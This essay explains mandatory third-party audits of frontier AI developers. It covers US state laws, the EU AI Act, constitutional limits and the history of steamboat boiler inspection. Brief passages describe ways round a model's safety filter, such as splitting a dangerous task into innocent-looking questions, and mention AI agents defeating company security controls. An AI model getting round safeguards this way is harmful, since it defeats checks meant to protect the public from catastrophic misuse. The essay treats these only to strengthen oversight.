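# Mandatory third-party audits of frontier AI systems: design and objections

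## What is a mandatory third-party audit of a frontier AI developer?

A mandatory third-party audit of a frontier AI developer is a legally required examination of a company that builds the most capable AI models. An independent body checks the company's claims, practices or systems against a stated standard and reports what it finds. Company accounts, aircraft and food have long undergone similar checks, but the requirement is very new for AI. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to impose it, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the duty doesn't start until 2028. So far, outsiders have mostly seen inside AI companies only what the companies agreed to show them.

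### Models, developers and frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and there are two main ways to decide which models qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than forty researchers, includes any model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Lawmakers tend to want a number they can look up. The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Cooley in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

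Computing power is only a stand-in for danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules focused on "pre-training", the first and longest phase of learning, but that reinforcement learning (later training that rewards good answers) and extra computation when a person uses the model have since grown in importance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which rewrote the bill in May, adds later training to the total but leaves out computation during use.

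A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model. A company that greatly extends what an existing model can do may also count, but a bank that uses another company's model for customer service does not.

A safety framework is the developer's published statement of which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a test result crosses some threshold. A framework might say that if a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the company will add certain safeguards before release. California also requires developers to publish such documents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The Illinois amendment lists ten topics a framework must address, including the thresholds, the safeguards and the protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). The amendment covers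 only catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Developers set their own thresholds within the required topics.

### Audits, evaluations, inspections and certificates

An audit is different from an evaluation, although people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluation tests what a model can or will do. Evaluators usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make such results informative outside the exact setting of the test. An audit may use evaluations, but it also draws on records, logs and interviews, and it compares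 all of this evidence with a standard. For example, a model's score on a test of biological knowledge is an evaluation result, and an audit would check whether the company did what it should have done after seeing that score.

An inspection is narrower and more physical than an audit. A qualified person with a right to enter examines equipment or premises. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, and it usually brings some benefit. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes and criticises a proposal for AI certification from the nonprofit Fathom. Governments would license private verifiers, and developers who volunteered and were certified would get partial protection from lawsuits. An audit need not lead to a certificate. The Illinois amendment calls for a signed report that describes any material deviations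 and recommends improvements.

Standards bodies also sort checks by who carries them out. BSI, the British standards organisation, applies the labels first, second and third party to every sort of assessment, from testing to certification. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has a stake in the product, typically as a customer, such as a hospital that tests a model before buying it. A third party is independent of both. Some AI cases don't fit these categories well, such as when OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems, because a rival is neither a customer nor disinterested. Being outside the company is not enough to make an evaluator independent, so Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

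### Three questions about one claim

An audit can assess at least three things: whether the company follows its own framework, whether it meets a standard someone else wrote, and whether the system is acceptably safe.

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons. In its framework, the developer promises more specifically that before each release, staff will send the model 1,000 dangerous requests with its filter switched on, and will release the model only if the filter stops at least 95% of them.

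To find out whether the company kept its promise, the auditor needs the test log, the dates, the release decision and proof that the version staff tested is the version on sale. It would also be sensible to rerun a sample of the test and ask the staff involved how it went. If all of this checks out, and staff ran the test on time, the filter stopped 962 requests and an executive approved the release two days later, then the company kept its promise. The auditor needs full access to the files to establish this, but very little knowledge of biology.

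This is close to what Illinois will require. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it verifies compliance with the developer's own framework and does not judge what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. The amendment also requires the auditor to assess internal controls and compliance with some publication duties. An audit against a developer's own framework can be no more useful than the commitments in it. The Center cites commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer could not breach whatever it did. Such audits also give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. The invented company took a risk by writing down 95%, and a competitor that promised only "appropriate testing" would have had a much easier audit to pass.

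Companies that voluntarily promised outside checks promised different things. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time provided for roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI committed to outside stress tests of its safeguards, but not to an audit of whether it followed its framework. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised the most, with yearly external audits of compliance and outside advice on its assessments.

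The second question needs a standard from outside the developer. Such a standard might require independent specialists to spend two weeks trying to defeat the filter, in several languages and through every product that contains the model. The developer's 1,000 requests were single messages in plain English, written by its own staff, so it would fail this standard even though it kept every promise it made. The auditor would also need more than logs. It would have to check who the testers were, what they tried and whether they reached every product, and know enough about biology to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

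This question is hard to answer at present because few such standards exist. Trade groups that opposed the Illinois bill argued that an audit duty was premature, partly for this reason. NYU Stern responds that the delay until 2028 leaves time to write standards, and that the audit Illinois chose depends on them less than a stricter one would. That seems right, but it means accepting that the Illinois audit mostly addresses the first question.

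The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, also stops short of an outside standard. Six technology companies agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls are "operating as intended", in the words of National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The accord contains no detailed technical standards, and the controls are judged against the company's own intentions. For the invented developer, the auditor would check that the filter stops the requests it was built to stop. This is more than checking that staff ran the test, but less than asking whether anyone outside the company would consider the filter good enough.

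The third question is much harder. To answer it, the auditor has to know how often a determined person gets past the filter, how much the model's answer adds to what that person could find elsewhere, how many people are likely to try, and what else would stop them. Somebody also has to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable, which no test can settle. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would nevertheless give part of this assessment to an outside organisation. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, that organisation would determine whether a company's protocols are rigorous enough for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk".

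The first and third questions can have very different answers. The filter missed 38 requests in 1,000, or 3.8%. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, a person who tried 18 wordings of a request would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.962¹⁸ ≈ 0.50), and after 50 attempts the chance would be about 86%. Real attempts are not independent. The company might close the account after the third try, or the attacker might find a wording that works every time, so the true figure could be much lower or much higher, and the 95% test does not show which.

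There are also ways round the filter altogether. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as if it were a finding about the whole, and they describe four ways it happens. All four would hurt the invented claim:

- The company keeps an internal research version of the model that has no filter.
- Engineers relax the filter's settings a week after the audit.
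- A user splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions, and the filter passes each of them.
- Somebody steals the weights and runs the model without any filter.

In each case the auditor answered the first question correctly, but the public is still exposed. A developer might also skip a promised approval meeting and still release a safe system, so a "no" to the first question is evidence of poor discipline and only indirectly of danger.

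### The case for compulsion

The simplest argument for making audits compulsory is that much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. If a model helps somebody cause an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought the product, and they will have had no way to see the test results beforehand. The company will have seen them, but it also has competitors and a release date, which Brundage and colleagues say can put pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early.

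Publishing everything would not solve the problem. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is hard to dismiss, and the second is at least common to every industry. Outsiders therefore need someone they can trust to examine the information for them. A voluntary audit would fail in the cases that matter most, because a company with a bad test result or an unfiltered internal model has the most to gain by refusing.

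Outsiders could see very little when developers were not required to give them access, according to Brundage and colleagues' account of the situation in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user: they could send requests to a model and read the replies. They rarely, if ever, saw training data or the inner workings of a model. Testing periods seldom exceeded a few weeks and sometimes lasted only days, under confidential contracts that each developer negotiated separately. Auditing as Brundage and colleagues fully define it, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist, though they cite one early and limited example, a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

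Some caution is in order because several of the authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, and the lead author, Miles Brundage, founded an institute to promote them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The authors also relied on their own experience where no published source existed. However, evaluators are among the best sources on what they were able to see.

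Access has improved since then. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would be able to see source code and training data and talk to its researchers, depending on the task. No law required the companies to give this access, which is far more than most evaluators had a year earlier.

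Audits may need to be mandatory because a company asked to volunteer usually agrees to a smaller audit instead of refusing outright, which can hide what it refused. The case for voluntary audits is that careful companies will volunteer and everyone can draw their own conclusions about those that refuse. This depends on outsiders being able to see what a company refused. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so one might discount its tone, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes similar limits, under which assessors from one of the four organisations must involve OpenAI before any substantive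 conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but finds that they fall short of what its chief executive had pledged. A clean result in the eventual reports could still mean either that there was nothing to find or that the assessors never met the person who knew about a problem.

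Market pressure could lead to some audits without a legal mandate. Brundage expects insurers and large business customers to start demanding them whether or not the law does. But an insurer cares about the claims it would have to pay and a customer about its own operations, so neither has much reason to ask about harm to others. If only the careful companies accept audits, they also bear an expense that their less careful competitors avoid, which is why Brundage and colleagues want wide participation.

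The argument supports a right to inspect that the developer cannot veto. It does not establish which of the three questions the auditor should answer, or whether the answers would be worth the cost. Two older approaches to dangerous industries provide evidence on these points. Under expert inspection, a qualified person with a legal right of entry examines the equipment, as inspectors did with steamboats and boilers in the nineteenth century. Under a publicity regime, an official body publishes accidents, findings or ratings and leaves the response to customers, courts, investors and the public.

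## What do current laws and agreements require?

Illinois law requires audits, while California and New York law do not, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California has started by regulating auditors, and New York relies on publication and incident reports. No court can enforce the White House accord. The European Union has a binding law, but the promise of outside testing is in its voluntary code of practice.

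### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that exceed its computing threshold and earned over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can be covered, but a start-up that earns $400 million is not, even if it uses investors' money to train an equally capable model.

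The Act's duties begin a year apart, so summaries of it can seem to disagree about when it starts. The X Radio reported that lawmakers moved the date from 2027 to 2028 during the amendments, which may have added to the confusion. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 for the Act as a whole and 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits, and the statute supports this. Developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027. The Act sets no date for the duty to report safety incidents and has no general effective-date clause, so that duty presumably starts in 2027 as well. A company that crosses the revenue threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

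The Act requires a developer to retain an auditor every year, but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The first public report could therefore appear well after January 2028.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which could make the audit less reliable. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. On a literal reading, an accounting firm that once contracted with such a specialist has that experience. The Act doesn't require auditors to be licensed, and it doesn't stop someone from leaving a developer one month and auditing it the next.

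The Act requires the auditor to check compliance only with Section 10, though Skadden describes the audit more broadly as a check of compliance with the Act's obligations. Section 10 covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, and summaries of risks from internal use of models. Developers normally send these summaries to the state in confidence every three months, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The duties to report incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could in principle give a clean report to a developer that had hidden an incident from the state. However, a framework has to describe how the company responds to incidents, so a thorough auditor might well find out.

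The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The text does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that it needs both, but "materials" more naturally means documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since security details could be stolen from an auditor's laptop, but they also make it harder for the auditor to show anyone else how it reached its conclusions.

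Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act permits redactions there too. This may be the weakest part of the law, because officials who suspect that a redaction hides a failure would need a lawsuit or some other legal power to see the removed text. The Act exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain full reports sometimes.

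Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. Under the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. Skipping the audit is a violation, and so is failing to comply with one's own framework, so an auditor's report of a deviation could give the attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case. The Act gives no one the power to stop a release because of a bad report.

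The first audit might go as follows for the invented developer that promised to test its filter with 1,000 dangerous requests before each release. The company hires an auditor in March 2028. The auditor reads the test logs in the company's office and finds that staff ran the test before three releases but skipped it before a fourth, because a competitor had just launched a rival product. The auditor does not have to judge whether stopping 95% of dangerous requests was good enough. The report describes the deviation and the reason for it, and recommends a system that blocks any release without a test result. A month later the public can read that the company missed a test, though the company may redact which model was involved if it can justify doing so. The attorney general can sue the company.

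### California regulates the auditors first

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California law that requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks, does not require anyone to audit them. In September 2026 the state added two laws about potential auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and that the two laws are a first step towards the infrastructure for later audit requirements.

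One of the laws, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from that company at market rates. However, the law does not require developers to engage a verifier or undergo an audit, according to the text on CalMatters' legislation tracker (*SB 813*, 2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, calls the framework voluntary.

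Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer for an audit. The original plan would have given a developer with a certified model a complete defence against injury lawsuits. Legislators softened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. The final law has neither, so a victim will not have to overcome a certificate that the developer paid for. It treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

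The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not:

- audit work that they designed or carried out themselves;
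- assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months;
- seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version has no waiting period. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the law's.

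AB 1405 is better than the Illinois Act in one respect, because it requires the auditor to describe the limits of the audit, including any "material gaps" in the evidence or access it had. Illinois requires a description of the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which may not reveal what was missing. But the California report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The main sanction against a bad auditor is removal from the register and referral to the attorney general, after a chance to correct the problem.

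On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom moved to speed up this timetable by signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and incidents in which AI agents defeated companies' security controls. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the criteria for verifiers are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than before, and the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, thirteen months earlier.

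The order also asked state agencies whether California should go further. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals under study:

- placing verifiers inside developers' laboratories to carry out regular audits;
- verifying the frameworks and risk assessments that companies already have to file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier checking that it works;
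- widening incident reports to include cases where a developer loses control of a model.

An executive order can direct state agencies, but these proposals would need changes to state law. The agencies' recommendations were due on 16 November and could form the basis of a special legislative session (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two days after the deadline, the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopts the first two proposals, California, unlike Illinois, will require an audit by people the state has already vetted.

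### New York, Massachusetts and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits, although New York City already requires bias audits of hiring algorithms. Skadden reports that the act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois's law and the same 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, whereas California allows 15 days. Two bills on verification, S10373 in the state Senate and A11636 in the Assembly, could bring New York's law closer to Illinois's.

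A Senate bill in Massachusetts would go further than Illinois by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports it and OpenAI supports a narrower version, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Four months is short for an audit, but a developer might release several versions of a frontier model in that time. An evaluation on a fixed schedule could easily miss the version that mattered, unless new releases also triggered a test.

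The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by having an outside organisation judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It would also preempt state rules within its scope.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and to assess and reduce its risks. The article does not require that an outsider do any of this.

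Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception reflects how few evaluators exist, but it also gives companies some reason not to look very hard for one.

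These evaluators test the model but need not check whether the company followed its framework, which is roughly the reverse of what Illinois requires. EU law does require yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

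### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 sets earlier deadlines than any of the laws. Milestones announced on 3 December call for an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and a review by a board committee by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

A company that misses a deadline breaks its promise but doesn't break the law. It might still face a deception claim if it falsely told the public that it had met the commitments. Without shared technical standards, six auditors could each examine a different company using different methods, and all report that the controls were working.

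### The measures compared

| Measure | Binding? | Applies to | Who picks the auditor | Audit standard | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes; audits from 1 January 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | The developer | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
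| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | On auditors; developers need no audit | Verifiers and AI auditors | The developer, if it wants an audit | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Auditors' details and methods; no duty to publish audit reports | Loss of designation or registration |
| California Executive Order N-9-26 | On state agencies | Agencies now; large developers if the legislature acts | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None for developers |
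| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No audit duty | None | Safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act yes; code voluntary | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer; the Commission can appoint its own experts | State-of-the-art evaluation of the model | Summaries where needed to reduce risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
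| White House Accord | No | Six signatories | The company | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | No enforceable duty | None in law |
| FRONTIER Act | No; a bill in Congress | Frontier AI companies | Depends on final text | Protocols that keep catastrophic risk acceptable | Depends on final text | None unless it passes |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | No | AI developers | Depends on final text | Evaluation of models every four months | Depends on final text | None unless it passes |
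| New York S10373 and A11636 | No | Depends on final text | Depends on final text | Depends on final text | Depends on final text | None unless they pass |

No binding US measure yet requires an auditor to judge a developer against a safety standard that the developer did not write. Illinois comes closest by requiring frameworks to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but a developer can comply by describing only modest plans to incorporate them.

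### Could Washington override the states?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Both are forms of preemption, which is probably the largest legal risk to the Illinois audit requirement, since Congress could remove the whole requirement with a single clause.

The President cannot do the same alone. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, but it repealed none of them. The California Governor's office attacked the order in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) as a threat to preempt laws that protect the public. Illinois passed its Act in 2026 despite what Skadden describes as strong opposition from the administration.

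A lawsuit would need some other legal ground, such as the rule that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models everywhere. An opponent could cite this as evidence that Illinois is in effect governing companies in California.

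The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Farmers lost their challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Like California's ban, the Illinois Act treats local and outside companies the same, so this challenge would probably fail too. Complying with several slightly different audit laws would still be expensive, and a court could weigh that cost.

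Illinois could keep most of its Act if Congress barred only state rules that conflict with a federal audit. If Congress barred all state rules on frontier safety, the Illinois audit would end even if a federal one had not begun. This is the main reason to read the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause together with its start dates. If a federal audit began three years after the state audits ended, neither would be required in the meantime, even if the federal audit were strict.

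Under Section 17 of the Illinois Act, the state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, so that a developer that complies with it also complies with the Act. The federal document must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The White House Accord would be unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

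### Inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the owner. Under that decision, however, inspectors can get a warrant by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan. They don't need evidence that it has broken the law.

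The US Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, which officials may inspect without a warrant if the law limits when and how they do so. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries in its past decisions: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. It refused to add hotels, even though they have long needed licences. Frontier AI companies have little history of regulation, so a legislature should not count on the exception. Danger alone has not usually been enough to qualify an industry, though a court might consider the potential danger of frontier AI closer to that of a mine than a hotel.

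The Illinois Act mostly avoids the Fourth Amendment problem. No official enters the building, the developer hires the auditor and sets the security rules, and the state must go to court to collect a penalty for refusing an audit, so a judge can hear the company's objections first. The Fourth Amendment may still apply to audits by private firms, however. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, although the Court upheld the tests as reasonable.

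California's proposal to place verifiers inside laboratories carries more constitutional risk, especially if they could demand any file at any moment. The legislature could reduce that risk without giving up much by letting a company challenge a demand before a neutral official and letting inspectors obtain a warrant if the company refuses. Choosing which companies to inspect in a neutral way would also be easy, because there are so few large developers that the state could inspect all of them every year. The Constitution mainly rules out surprise visits with no judge involved, which is a real loss when inspectors need records that staff could delete in minutes.

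### Forced publication

The First Amendment limits what a state can make a company say. States have the most latitude when they require plain facts about a product or service. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Later courts have disagreed about how far this standard extends beyond advertising.

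A more recent California case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), is less encouraging. A federal appeals court blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought the law forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. The court's decisions bind federal trial courts in California but not in Illinois, where a judge could rule differently.

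Much of an AI audit should fall on the safer side of this line because it consists of facts, such as how many dangerous requests a filter stopped or when staff ran the test. A requirement that a company explain what it considers an acceptable risk of mass death looks more like a demand for an opinion. The audit report is somewhere in between, because it contains the auditor's views but Illinois makes the developer publish them on its own website. A state could weaken the complaint that it was forcing the company to speak by publishing the reports itself.

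Trade secrets raise a separate problem under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's test data as property and held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing it if the law had promised confidentiality when the company submitted it. Illinois reduces this risk by letting developers redact their trade secrets. A law that gave regulators the full report in confidence and the public a redacted version would probably reduce it as much.

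## Did compulsory inspection make steamboats and boilers safer?

Compulsory inspection probably made American steamboats safer, but only after Congress strengthened the law. Congress first required boiler inspections in 1838, with no visible effect on the accident figures. It passed a much stronger law in 1852, and over the next eight years steamboats on the western rivers had about a quarter as many boiler explosions per passenger-mile as in the previous eight. Part of that improvement would have come anyway. In Britain, however, where factory owners could choose whether to have their boilers inspected, recorded explosions roughly doubled or more in each decade from the 1830s to the 1860s.

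### Why boilers burst

A boiler bursts when the steam pressure is too high or the metal has become too weak to hold it. On riverboats, the metal often weakened because the boiler ran short of water. Hot gas from the furnace passed through the boiler in iron tubes called flues, and the water around the flues kept them from overheating. The pump that supplied the water ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning at the landing anyway, because raising steam again would have taken time. As the water boiled away, it left the metal exposed to the heat. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a study of the western rivers from 1825 to 1860, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) point out that the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks.

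In British factories, people sometimes raised the boiler pressure on purpose. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes users who put bricks on safety valves, which are supposed to release steam before the pressure becomes dangerous. One factory inspector doubted that even one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. The inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above them.

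Steamboat owners often could not judge the danger of a boiler explosion. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council to study steamboat safety consulted scientists but reached no definite conclusion about why boilers exploded, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Many people believed that water turned into hydrogen inside the boiler and then blew up. Some river engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. Passengers knew even less and had no practical way to check the thickness of a boiler's plates before buying a ticket. Even owners who understood the risk had limited reason to spend money on reducing it, because victims rarely sued and many owners had too little money to pay damages.

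### Three attempts at a law

*Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, lists the obstacles in Congress: steamboat owners objected, nobody agreed on the causes of explosions, and many members doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Three months later, Congress passed the first federal safety law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

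| | 1838 | 1852 | 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the inspectors | A federal judge, when an owner applied | A customs officer, a judge and a supervising inspector, with Treasury approval | As in 1852 |
| How inspectors earned their money | $5 from the owner for each inspection | Salary of $200 to $2,000 a year | Salary of $800 to $2,200 a year |
| Test of the boiler | None specified | Yearly water-pressure test | Yearly water-pressure test, plus tests of the metal plates |
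| After a refusal | The owner could not renew the licence, but could ask another inspector | No new inspection until the owner fixed the fault | As in 1852, with a $500 penalty for ignoring a repair order |
| Who checked the inspectors | Nobody in particular | Nine supervising inspectors | Ten supervising inspectors under an inspector-general |
| Boats | Those carrying goods or passengers | Passenger boats, except ferries | Most steam vessels, including ferries, tugs and freight boats |

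The 1838 Act made inspections compulsory, but they were often worthless. Owners needed an inspector's favourable opinion to keep a boat's licence and paid him directly, so an inspector who refused many certificates could expect fewer customers. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when not fraudulent. They add that even a thorough look at a boiler revealed almost nothing without a pressure test, which the Act did not require.

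The 1838 Act also tried to make people careful through the courts. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a crew member whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. Few victims sued. According to a document printed by the U.S. Congress around 1840, the Act had helped "in some degree" but fell far short, and there were 41 accidents on western waters in 1839 alone. Rates from Langlois and colleagues imply only about seven boiler explosions that year, so most of the 41 accidents must have had other causes, such as fires and snags (sunken trees that tore open hulls), which boiler inspection could not have prevented.

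In 1852 the U.S. Congress made steamboat owners pay the customs office for inspections instead of paying the inspector. The inspector drew a fixed salary whether he passed the boat or not, and if he took any other fee he lost his post and could go to prison for six months. Owners still paid for inspections, so Langlois and colleagues aren't quite right that the government took over the cost. Section 31 of the new Act charged owners between $20 and $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat. Under the old Act, two boiler inspections and one hull inspection a year would have cost as little as $15.

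The new inspectors also had a definite test. They filled a high-pressure boiler with water and pumped it up to one and a half times its maximum permitted working pressure, so a boiler limited to 110 pounds per square inch had to withstand 165. Compressed water stores far less energy than steam, so a weak boiler would leak or split without a violent explosion. Inspectors could also use the test before anyone had settled why boilers burst. The test did not prevent boilers from running low on water at the dock, so the Act separately required a water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving.

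An inspector who refused a certificate had to give his reasons in writing, and no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had dealt with them. This stopped owners from looking for a more lenient board. An owner who thought the refusal unfair could appeal to a supervising inspector. Local inspectors also had to look at boats arriving and departing between the annual inspections, and could order repairs.

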